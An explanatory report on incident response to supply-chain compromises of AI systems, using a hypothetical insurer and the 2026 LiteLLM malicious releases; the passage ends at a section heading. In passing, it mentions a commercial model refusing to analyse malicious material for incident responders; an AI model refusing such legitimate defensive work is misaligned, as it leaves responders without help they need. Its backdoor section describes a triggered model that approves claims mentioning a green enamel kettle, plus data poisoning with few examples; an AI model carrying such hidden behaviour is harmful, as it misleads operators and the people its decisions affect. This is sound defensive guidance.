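# Responding to a supply-chain compromise of an AI system: isolation, rollback and exposure audit

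## The parts of an AI system that come from outside, and how each can go bad

The supply chain of an AI system is the set of components made by others that its operator uses to build and run it. Some are ordinary software, while others, such as trained models and training datasets, are specific to AI. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker plants something harmful in one of these components, and the operator unknowingly downloads it. The operator then has to find out where the component ran, stop it, go back to a sound version, and work out what the attacker could have seen or changed in the meantime.

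*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the dependencies of 48 open-source projects of the kind that a production AI system combines. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. An operator who runs only a few of the 48 projects will have fewer dependencies, but still far more code than anyone reads.

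### One request, from question to answer

As a hypothetical example, an insurer runs an assistant that helps its staff handle claims. The assistant is built on an open-weight model, meaning that the developer released its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs) for anyone to download. The insurer downloaded the model from a public registry and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 4,000 examples of claims questions with good answers. The insurer's own staff and an outside contractor wrote this fine-tuning corpus. The assistant handles 120,000 requests a day, or 5,000 an hour if they arrive evenly. A database keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days, so it holds about 3.6 million pairs.

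Suppose a claims handler asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The application sends the question to a gateway, a program that sits between applications and several model providers and holds the keys to them. The gateway checks that the application may use the assistant, then picks a model. Normally it picks the insurer's own model, but it also has a key to an outside provider for busy hours. The gateway passes the question to the inference engine (vLLM is a common one), which has the model's weights loaded in memory and computes the answer piece by piece. The engine needs two small files that came with the model. The tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes, and the chat template lays out the conversation in the model's input format. The answer goes back through the gateway, which uses a stored password to write the question and answer to the log database.

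The gateway and the engine are both inference libraries that the insurer did not write. They came from a package index, a public store of installable software such as PyPI for Python. The insurer's build system installed them into a container image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. It built that image on a base image that somebody else had put in a container registry, a store for such images. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an image like this contains the dependencies of every layer beneath it, but no single file lists them all.

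The weights, tokenizer and chat template come from the model registry in one bundle, along with configuration files and sometimes code. Hugging Face, the main public registry, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

Nearly every component can read some credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that one program uses to prove its identity to another. The insurer's gateway can read the database password and the outside provider's key. The build system typically has more credentials, since it needs permission to fetch packages, publish images and change what runs in production.

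### Vulnerable and compromised

A component is vulnerable when it contains a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. It is compromised when an attacker has altered it or controls it.

The insurer's gateway might have a bug that lets a stranger read its configuration by sending a malformed request. The gateway is then vulnerable, but the bug does no harm unless someone sends that request. If the newest release instead contains an attacker's code that copies the configuration to the attacker's server at start-up, the harm begins when the program first runs. Attackers published a release of the gateway LiteLLM that stole credentials in early 2026, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount.

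The US cybersecurity agency CISA has separate procedures for vulnerabilities and incidents. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw somewhere, CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tell federal agencies to find the systems that have it, fix them, usually with a patch, and check them for signs of exploitation. Each system is then classed as "not affected", "susceptible" (vulnerable, with no signs of exploitation) or "compromised" (vulnerable, with signs of exploitation). If there are signs, the agency must immediately start the incident response procedure, which covers containment, removal of the attacker and recovery.

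These categories do not quite fit a malicious release. In the vulnerability playbook, a compromised system is one with a flaw that someone exploited, but a machine that ran the attacker's gateway may have had no flaw. The insurer can install a clean release within minutes, but the attacker will still have the database password, which may give access to 3.6 million logged conversations. Treating a compromise as a vulnerability therefore ends the response too early. The opposite mistake only wastes money, because the insurer rebuilds machines and replaces keys over a bug that nobody exploited. The label "susceptible" does not settle which situation the insurer is in. It means that searchers found no signs of compromise, which is weak evidence if the gateway kept poor logs.

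### What the attacker gains

An attacker may be able to run code on the operator's machines, change how the model behaves, or both, depending on whether the compromised part is an inference library, a model's weights or a fine-tuning corpus.

An attacker who controls an inference library can run code with the library's permissions, which are extensive in a gateway. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents and the software around them, notes that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code into the path of every request. At the insurer, twelve hours of this would give the attacker access to 60,000 questions and answers. The same code could also rewrite answers on their way back. The assistant would then give wrong advice even though its weights were unchanged, and a test run directly on the model would not detect the problem. Some attackers have smaller aims. NCSC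 New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance issued jointly by agencies of eight countries, mentions a compromised AI library in 2024 whose users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

Weights are only numbers. They cannot open a file or send a password anywhere, and an attacker who tampers with them gains a model that behaves differently. But operators rarely download bare weights. Some model file formats can carry program code that runs on loading, and a repository may include scripts besides. In February 2024, Cesarano and Monperrus report, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that would run on any machine that loaded them. A bad bundle can thus give the attacker both gains, where weights in a format that stores nothing but numbers give one. (Attackers can hide malware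 among the numbers, but some other code has to extract and run it.)

The smaller files can also change a model's behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator loads on top of a model. A malicious adapter changes what the model does without altering the base weights.

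The fine-tuning corpus gives an attacker the least direct control over the system. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker supplies a maliciously built model. Poisoning the insurer's corpus affects the model only when the insurer trains on it. The attacker can then alter the model's behaviour, but the corpus can't run code because it is a plain text file. The attacker may not need many examples, since NIST describes data poisoning as potentially practical with a relatively small portion of the dataset. One per cent of the insurer's corpus would be 40 examples, which might take one person at the contractor an afternoon.

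Some applications turn a model's output into a command and execute it without human review, so a poisoned model can run code through them. The insurer's assistant only shows text to a claims handler, so a poisoned model could change that text but could not run code this way.

Compromising some parts also casts doubt on more of the system than compromising others. An attacker who ran code inside the gateway may have been able to reach the server with the weights and replace them, or edit the corpus before the next training run. A poisoned corpus gives no comparable reason to distrust the gateway. A library incident can therefore put the most parts in doubt at the start, even though it looks like the most ordinary of these cases.

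### Backdoors

Altered behaviour can be invisible in normal use. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. For example, a tampered claims model might recommend payment whenever a claim mentions a green enamel kettle, and handle every other claim competently. The insurer could monitor 120,000 requests a day for a month and see nothing wrong if no claim mentioned such a kettle.

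Fine-tuning the model for claims work would not necessarily remove such a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned the model, and other research in which they persisted through additional safety training. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found a recurring pattern in which an attacker inserts malicious content into one component and it takes effect later in another. The bad component may therefore have been in place for months before the first strange answer.

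### Digests, pinning and signatures

To check that a component is the right one, operators mostly use methods that long predate language models. The simplest is the digest (also called a hash or checksum), a short value that a standard procedure such as SHA-256 computes from a file's contents and that changes if the file changes. The SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A model file of many gigabytes gets a digest of the same length, and altering one weight changes it. Publishers post digests so that users can check the files they download. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), for example, includes SHA-256 values for all the releases that the maintainers audited after their incident.

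A matching digest shows that the user has the file the publisher described, but not that the file is good. NCSC New Zealand warns that such checks miss any change made before publication. For ordinary software, an outsider can partly remedy this by rebuilding the program from its source code under the same conditions and checking whether the digest is the same. This does not work for trained weights. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that small differences in the order and rounding of calculations compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. Retraining would therefore fail to reproduce the digest even if nobody had tampered with the published weights. Nor can anyone read the weights, as they might read a script, to see what they will do.

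Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or digest, where the default is often to accept the newest. If the insurer's build file pins a library to version 2.4.1, a malicious 2.4.2 published overnight will not enter the next build. LiteLLM's maintainers gave pinning as part of the reason that customers who ran their official container image escaped the bad releases. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU to its users, repeats their statement that the image pins its dependencies and did not rely on the compromised packages. An operator who pinned the malicious release, however, will keep reinstalling it. A model behind another company's interface can be pinned only if that company offers fixed versions; otherwise the company can replace the model without telling anybody.

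A signature is cryptographic proof that a particular key or build process issued a file. Suppose a model's developer signs each release with a private key and publishes the matching public key. If someone breaks into the registry and replaces both the file and its posted digest, the new file will pass the digest check but fail the signature check. But an attacker inside the developer's build system can get malicious code signed like any other release, and the signature will be valid.

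### Credential rotation and the runbook

None of these checks helps with a secret that has already leaked. That requires credential rotation, which means revoking a key, token or password and issuing a new one. If the insurer gives its gateway a new database password but leaves the old one working, the attacker can still use the old one. If the malicious gateway is still running when the new password arrives, the attacker gets that too. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, lists changing passwords and rotating keys as containment steps, alongside isolating the affected systems. Credentials can be the main loss even when the victim is a model registry. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to several credentials and some internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

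Somebody has to decide who does these things and in what order, preferably before an incident. A runbook (many guides call it a playbook) is a written sequence of actions, with owners and decision points, for handling one kind of incident. The insurer's runbook might have the on-call engineer take the gateway off the network and, if a malicious release ran on it, have the security lead order rotation of every credential the release could read. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should work on. Incident response frameworks and playbooks tailored to AI supply chains came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance, which suggests that the participants saw them as a cheap improvement more than a decisive one.

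Runbooks usually follow the phases of incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide, describes an older scheme with four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment keeps the damage from spreading, eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind, and recovery restores the service. The 2025 guide regroups the work under six functions. Govern, identify and protect go on all the time, while detect, respond and recover make up the response itself. The scheme changed because responders used to finish most incidents in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait until the end to apply the lessons.

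## Finding the affected systems and isolating them

Isolation is the part of containment that deals with the bad component. A component is isolated when it can no longer act or send data out, nothing can copy it onward, and the evidence of what it did is preserved. The steps depend on the component. A malicious gateway acts by running code, so isolating it means stopping that code. Tampered weights act only through the answers the engine computes from them, so disconnecting the model server from the internet doesn't stop wrong answers from reaching a claims handler. For a poisoned corpus, the main step is keeping the file out of the next training run.

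Shutdown, patching and removal each have a place once the affected system has been isolated. Shutdown stops the gateway but wipes its memory. Many operators also use an orchestrator, a program such as Kubernetes that starts containers and replaces them when they fail, and it may replace the gateway with another from the same bad image. Patching is the right remedy for a flaw, but the attacker keeps whatever the old version leaked, and the patch can overwrite files that investigators need. Removal deletes the evidence along with the component and usually misses copies in package caches, image registries and backups.

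### What the published guides prescribe

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) separates containment from eradication, which includes deleting malware and disabling breached accounts. One of its examples of containment is automatically halting an infected container. At the insurer, this would stop a malicious gateway within seconds but lose the contents of its memory. NIST recommends collecting evidence but doesn't specify whether to do so before or after containment. It deliberately leaves out such details because it thinks they change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for a single static publication.

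The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, gets closer to a procedure. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes six sample playbooks in CACAO, a format for response workflows that people or software can carry out step by step. The playbook for poisoned training data goes like this:

1. The workflow starts and leads straight to a scan.
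2. The scan runs a code notebook over the training file to look for odd labels or a shift in the mix of examples. A data point that scores above 0.85 counts as anomalous.
3. A person reviews the scores, compares them with known poisoning patterns such as backdoor signatures, and confirms how likely poisoning is.
4. The workflow ends.

The workflow has no branch for a positive finding. If the insurer's reviewer confirms that 40 of the 4,000 examples are poisoned, the workflow ends, while the model trained on those examples keeps answering 5,000 requests an hour and the next training run stays on the schedule. The file describes itself as a detection playbook, but when the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) announced the framework, it said that each playbook includes containment steps and recovery procedures, and this one has neither. The format allows such steps, since the playbook for malicious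 entries in an AI agent's memory goes on to quarantine the session, alert the response team and prune the memory. None of the six playbooks covers a malicious library or a tampered model bundle.

In its general guidance, the Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containment. Responders who follow this literally would leave the attacker connected while they copy files.

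The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has the opposite problem. Its supply-chain chapter advises checking whether critical business processes depend on the model's outputs, then taking the model offline if feasible. For a model developed in-house, the listed steps are to remove the container, disable the API endpoints and disconnect the model server from production networks. The guide covers forensic preservation only later, under post-incident activity, where it gives a useful list of what to keep: the compromised files, inference and access logs, and records of builds and deployments. A responder who follows the guide in order will remove the container before reaching the advice to preserve its contents. However, OWASP presents the guide as a complement to existing processes, so a team with its own forensic routine might avoid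 this.

Gekker and colleagues, in their July 2026 agenda, call current AI response practice "fragmented and sometimes improvised". They write that established procedures already cover data leaks but largely leave out attacks on a model's integrity. This is expert judgement, not a measurement of how organisations respond, though the gaps in the guides are consistent with it. They also call for clearly defined authority to isolate endpoints and pause fine-tuning. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes an example for taking a model offline, in which the incident commander is accountable, an AI engineer carries out the decision, and legal staff advise.

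### Working out where the component ran

Responders first need to know which systems contain the compromised component. An AI bill of materials helps by listing the libraries, models and datasets that make up an AI system, with their versions. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for these inventories in May 2026. According to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, they fall into seven groups, which cover the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the system as a whole, its security and its performance, along with metadata. These elements supplement the ordinary software bill of materials. The US agency CISA and its foreign partners updated the baseline for that in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

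A few of the elements matter most for incident response. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions digests, dependency relationships, model lineage and the provenance of datasets. The last two are additions for AI that ordinary software inventories lack. Suppose the base model that the insurer downloaded turns out to be tampered with. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the insurer's own model has a different digest, and a search for the bad digest will miss it. Responders can still find it if the inventory records that it was derived from the base model.

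An inventory that omits indirect dependencies can miss affected systems. In its alert on the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, the security company NSFOCUS named DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI and OpenHands among the applications that reference the library. A data scientist at the insurer could have installed LiteLLM unknowingly by installing one of these. Responders should therefore search the packages that are actually installed, because a project's declared list usually omits indirect dependencies. Installations that fetched an earlier version of LiteLLM did not receive the malicious code, so NSFOCUS is too broad in counting all such applications as affected.

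A bill of materials describes what went into a build, but responders need other records to tell whether and when the result ran. Build logs usually show which version the installer chose and when, and LiteLLM's notice on the March incident links to scripts that search two common build services for the bad versions. The log is often the only trace left, since many build machines exist for only a few minutes. Laptops and shared notebooks may have no central log, so someone has to inspect them one by one.

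Container image tags often give investigators false reassurance. Besides its digest, an image usually has a tag, a readable name such as "latest" that the publisher can move from one image to another. Suppose the insurer's configuration specifies the gateway's "latest" image. One server started on Monday and received a clean image. Another started on Wednesday, after the tag had moved, and received a malicious one. Both are listed as running "latest". On Thursday the publisher withdraws the malicious image and moves the tag to a fixed one. An investigator who then downloads "latest" and scans it will find nothing wrong, because that image never ran at the insurer. Publishers can also move tags that look like version numbers. To identify the image that ran, investigators need the digest that the orchestrator or container software recorded when each container started.

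The files on a disk can differ from the code in memory. If an engineer upgrades the gateway's package without restarting the program, a package listing shows the clean version while the old one is still running.

It is also a mistake to treat every copy of a malicious package as an infection. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM (2026) announced that its users were safe because its gateway calls Mistral's service directly, without installing or importing the package, and the malware ran only on import. By the same reasoning, a machine where the package was installed but never imported would also be safe, but only if researchers have established what triggers the malware. Some malicious packages run during installation, so they can compromise a machine even if they are never imported.

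Once responders know where the component ran, they need to know what it could reach. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking not only what the attacker did, but also which documents and tools were reachable from the compromised session and which other systems trusted the model's outputs. NIST advises looking for signs of the incident on other potential targets, and warns that a superficial search can let an attack continue elsewhere unnoticed. A system with missing records should stay on the list of potentially affected systems until there is a positive reason to remove it.

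### The availability window and the exposure window

Advisories about malicious releases usually state the availability window, the time during which people could download the release. Each operator has its own exposure window, which begins when the release first runs in the operator's system and ends only when someone has both removed it and revoked the credentials it could reach.

The exposure window can be much longer than the time a malicious release is available. LiteLLM says the malicious releases of 24 March 2026 were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. But the security company SOCRadar points out that a copied credential stays usable until someone rotates it. An operator that installed one of the releases at 11:00 and rotated its keys two days later would have had an exposure window of about two days.

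Searching only the 40 minutes when the bad release was publicly available can miss affected systems. SOCRadar's audit window runs to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the release appeared. A wide range makes sense because many organisations keep a local mirror of the public package index to speed up their builds. A mirror that fetched the release during those 40 minutes could keep supplying it for days after the public index withdrew it.

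First reports may also be wrong. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published another malicious version, this time to container registries as well. The maintainers posted updates throughout the day and later acknowledged that parts of them were inaccurate or incomplete. Responders should record which version of an advisory they used and repeat the search if the advisory changes.

### The order of isolation

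None of the published guides gives a complete sequence for responding to a compromised AI component. The sequence below arranges their advice to stop the harm early without destroying the evidence.

1. Freeze deployments and ingestion. Ingestion means taking in new data, packages or models. Automatic scaling, scheduled builds and training runs can all make new copies of the bad component while people are trying to contain it. The freeze has to cover the automatic replacement of failed containers too, because a gateway that loses its network may look broken to the orchestrator. LiteLLM describes incidents in April 2026 in which customers' databases became unreachable, the gateway froze while reconnecting, and Kubernetes killed it for failing its health checks. The maintainers have fixed that bug, but responders who cut off a gateway on purpose could cause the same thing and lose its memory.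 The freeze should also suspend the deletion of old logs. The insurer's database drops records after 30 days, so every day of investigation would otherwise cost it 120,000 of its oldest prompts and answers.

2. Block outbound traffic. This stops theft in progress and cuts off the attacker's instructions. Responders should set the block on network equipment outside the affected machine, since malicious code with enough privileges can undo a block set on the machine itself. They should also close connections that are already open, which some firewalls leave alone when a rule changes. The block has to include internal destinations such as the log database.

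3. Suspend agents' tool access. An AI agent can send emails, change records or run commands through tools on other machines, and it may still be working through instructions that a compromised gateway or model produced earlier. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke an agent's access to one connector within minutes, without redeploying the application. That is also easy to undo, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that containment should be reversible.

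4. Capture memory, disk and logs, in that order. Memory disappears first, so it comes first. Responders pause the process, which stops it executing but keeps its memory, and then make the copies from outside the affected machine where they can. (LiteLLM has warned users against running Python on an infected host, where starting Python can start the malware.) They should record a digest of every copy and store the copies where nobody can alter them. A memory copy may contain passwords and customers' questions, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

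5. Move users to a fallback. Unless lives or critical operations depend on the service, this can wait for the capture, because building a replacement in a hurry tends to overwrite the original. It also gives responders time to check that the fallback is sound. A manual fallback touches no machines and can begin immediately.

6. Revoke credentials from a clean machine. The machine must be one where the component never ran, or the attacker may see the new credentials as someone types them. Credentials that can create other credentials or publish software come first, since an attacker can use them to get back in. Responders should then try each old credential and confirm that it fails.

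Whether the last step should come last is debatable. A stolen password works from anywhere, so the attacker can keep using it while the team copies disks. The reason for waiting applies mainly to issuing new credentials, which a malicious program could also steal if it is still connected. The team can revoke the old credentials without issuing new ones. If two people are free, one should start revoking as soon as the outbound block is in place, while the other captures the evidence. Someone working alone may reasonably revoke the most powerful credentials before copying anything.

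A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators cannot count on reproducing a bad answer by asking again. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore rely on replay, which means reconstructing events from logged prompts, outputs and tool calls. They also warn that a leading commercial model may refuse to analyse malicious material because of its safety rules, and suggest having an open-weight model ready in an isolated environment.

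### When stopping the process destroys the evidence

The October version of LiteLLM contained compiled malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code remotely, according to LiteLLM. These tools may exist only in memory, so an operator who kills the process may erase them and never learn how the attacker used the malware. The operator can still examine the malicious release on disk to find out what it was able to do.

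Leaving the process running also carries risk. The insurer's gateway handles about 83 requests a minute, so a ten-minute memory capture with the network open would expose about 830 more conversations. The main risk is that the gateway's database password opens 3.6 million stored conversations, and an attacker who has not yet copied them could do so in those ten minutes. With outbound traffic blocked, the same capture exposes nothing further. This is why responders block the network first, then copy the memory, then shut the process down. NIST discusses a related practice, in which responders move an attacker into a monitored environment to gather evidence, and warns that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems.

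The team may be unable to block the connection because it doesn't control the network, or because the person who does is asleep. If nobody can cut the connection within a few minutes, the on-call engineer should kill the process and accept the loss of its memory. Without that memory, the insurer will have to assume that the attacker took everything the gateway could read. Blocking also carries a risk, though a smaller one, because some malware deletes its traces when it loses contact with its server. The pause should therefore follow the block within seconds. On a virtual machine, responders can often save the memory and disk in a single snapshot.

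### When the fallback contains the same component

When the insurer's own model is busy, the gateway sends requests to an outside provider. Switching to that provider would not shut out the attacker if the gateway is compromised, because every request would still pass through it. The attacker could read every question and rewrite every answer, while the staff believed they had dealt with the problem.

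Whether a fallback is safe depends on which part is suspect:

| Suspect part | Outside provider, through the gateway | Earlier version of the insurer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Unsafe: same gateway | Unsafe: same gateway |
| Inference engine | Usable if the attacker did not get from the engine to the gateway | Unsafe: same engine |
| Downloaded model bundle | Usable if no code in the bundle ran, or if it could not reach the gateway | Unsafe if built from the same bundle |
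| Fine-tuning corpus | Usable | Usable only if its training data did not include the poisoned examples |

A bill of materials lets responders quickly check whether a fallback system is affected too. They compare its components with the suspect one by digest and lineage, then determine whether the suspect component could have altered any of them. A second data centre usually contains the suspect component, because operators tend to run identical images in both centres. Choosing an earlier version to return to permanently takes more evidence, but a fallback only has to be free of the suspect component for the few days it is in use.

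If the gateway is suspect, the insurer has two sound choices. It can connect the application directly to the outside provider with a new key, which takes some hours of engineering. Or it can ask claims handlers to look up policies themselves, which is slow and unpopular but works immediately.

### The insurer's response, hour by hour

Suppose a malicious release of the gateway is on the public package index from 01:10 to 01:50 one night. The insurer has not pinned the gateway's version, so its nightly build installs the release at 01:30. At 01:35, an automated test imports it on the build machine. The new image goes into production at 02:00.

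The on-call engineer reads the advisory at 13:40. By 13:45 she has frozen deployments, automatic restarts, the next fine-tuning run and the deletion of old logs. She finds the bad version in the build log and its digest in the orchestrator's records for three gateway containers. At 14:00 she blocks all traffic to and from them, and claims handlers go back to looking up policies by hand. The gateway has been in production for twelve hours and has handled 60,000 requests.

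The assistant has no tools, so the third step takes her only a minute, to confirm that no program executes its answers. Then she pauses the containers and copies their memory and disks. The build machine disappeared at 01:50, so only its log remains, and the security lead has to treat every credential on it as stolen. He starts revoking them at 14:15 from a laptop that has never run the gateway, beginning with the key that can publish images.

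At 15:00 a search of installed packages finds the same release on a data scientist's notebook server, as an indirect dependency of another tool. It was installed at 09:15, more than seven hours after the public index withdrew the release. The insurer's own package mirror had kept a copy. The engineer isolates the server in the same way and blocks the release on the mirror.

The notebook server could edit the fine-tuning corpus, so the library incident puts the training data in doubt too. The run the engineer froze at 13:45 would have started that evening on a file the attacker might have changed. The corpus stays frozen until somebody has compared it with an earlier copy.

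The availability window was 40 minutes, but the insurer's exposure window lasted almost 16 hours, from 01:35, when the build machine first executed the release, to 17:30, when the security lead revoked the last credential. If he had counted only until the gateways went off the network, he would have missed three and a half hours in which some of the stolen credentials still worked.

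## Malicious releases of an inference library

The insurer's case is invented, but it resembles two real incidents of 2026. On 24 March and again on 21 October, attackers published releases of the gateway LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines they ran on. In March they used a stolen publishing token. In October they took over the project's release pipeline, which built, signed and published their malware like any other update.

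A release of a library is compromised when a file that people download under its name contains code that an attacker put there, whether or not the project's source code is clean. Saying that LiteLLM was compromised is therefore too vague, because only some of its files were. In March, the attackers' code was only in two versions of the package on PyPI, and the project's source code and official container image were clean. In October, the package and container images published as 1.107.0 were compromised, but the source code labelled with that number was clean. An operator's own system becomes compromised once the attacker's code runs on it, so responders need to know what makes that code run.

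### 24 March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. Aqua later said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

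LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check without pinning its version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The poisoned scanner could read the pipeline's environment, which held the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The group used that token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly, without going through the pipeline.

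HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the two versions started their malicious code differently. In 1.82.7, the code was in the module that runs the gateway and ran only when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup hook, a file called litellm_init.pth. Whenever Python starts, it reads the .pth files in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally list more folders to search, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", a feature some legitimate tools use for set-up. With 1.82.8 installed, any Python program in the affected environment therefore started the malware, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

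A machine that had installed 1.82.7 as an unused dependency was therefore probably safe. A machine with 1.82.8 was safe only if nobody started Python in that environment again, which was unlikely because running pip, the usual tool for installing Python packages, starts Python.

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys (which open remote machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, build secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* reports that it encrypted the data so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to domains that imitated those of LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. An operator who recorded the traffic can see that data left, but can't decrypt it to check which credentials it contained. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), an advisory on the March releases, therefore tells users to assume that any credential available to the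 environment leaked.

Pinning kept the malware out of the official LiteLLM container image, and a PyPI token gives no control over a container registry. But LiteLLM warned that anyone who built their own image that day with an unpinned install command could have received the malware.

### How long the March releases were available

The maintainers' figure of about 40 minutes, counted from 10:39 UTC, is probably wrong. In April, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, who work on PyPI's security, published an incident report on LiteLLM. By their timeline, the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the releases, which blocks further downloads, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload.

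The download numbers are also evidence that the malicious versions were available for more than 40 minutes. Fiedler and Larson report more than 119,000 downloads of those versions and estimate that people install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every user fetched the newest release. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46 per cent, a plausible share for users who do not pin the version. This is not proof, because installations bunch at certain hours, but the rate would have had to be at least 75 per cent above average to produce that many downloads in 40 minutes.

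Other accounts give different lengths, partly because they use different end points. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the quarantine at 13:38, nearly three hours after 10:39, and the permanent deletion at 15:27. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* counts about five and a half hours, up to a deletion at around 16:00. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* starts its window at about 09:00. The releases were most likely available for two and a half to three hours, but an operator should search the widest range, from 09:00 to 16:00.

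### What the stolen archive proves

In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. It contained 433,909 files, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of them, all dumps from build machines, to 2,488 company domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, identified close to 2,500 organisations in a dataset of about 434,000 files. The nearly equal file counts suggest that the two companies examined the same data, although Help Net Security calls CloudSEK's dataset separate. If the data is the same, CloudSEK's count adds little confirmation.

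The archive is good evidence that the malware worked and that secrets from a large number of build machines reached the thieves. It also fits Comet's view that build pipelines were the most likely victims, since they hold powerful credentials and install packages on every run.

CloudSEK stresses that its count of 2,488 companies measures exposure, not confirmed breaches. Matching files to companies is also uncertain. In one dump, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names pointed to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. The true number of companies could be higher, because many of the files contain passwords and keys without any clue to their owner, so a company missing from the list still has to do its own search. The number of files is not a count of victims either, since one infected machine could have sent several.

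### 21 October: malware from the official pipeline

LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that within days of the malicious releases in March, the maintainers had replaced their keys, deleted roughly 6,000 open branches and pinned the GitHub add-ons in their pipeline. They also adopted Trusted Publishers, which gives the pipeline a short-lived PyPI token for each release, so a thief could no longer steal a publishing token and use it weeks later.

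The October attack used a key that leaked after these events. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the maintainers' root-cause analysis of 23 October, traces the attack to a configuration file added to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's own installation of an experimental platform for AI agents. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file's entry in the repository and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But "key revocation did not occur for the master key", which kept working for another 136 days, and overwriting the file could not remove any copies that others had already made.

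On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes on GitHub. A token limited to that job would have been enough, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker never had to supply a second factor, even for sensitive changes.

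The attacker used the owner's rights to run code in the build pipeline that copied out its secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then proposed a change to the repository that controls releases, to make it fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. When the change was not approved, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push it anyway. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the new source was a repository called Berri-AI/litellm; the real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.

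A release normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule to ship fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that relaxing the rule may not have been decisive, since somebody with the owner's token could have removed it anyway. They think the attacker used several accounts to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log.

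According to reports from the first two days, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. The analysis of 23 October replaced that account of how the attack began. A response team that settled on the first explanation would have patched the gateway but might have left the master key working.

### How far the October release spread

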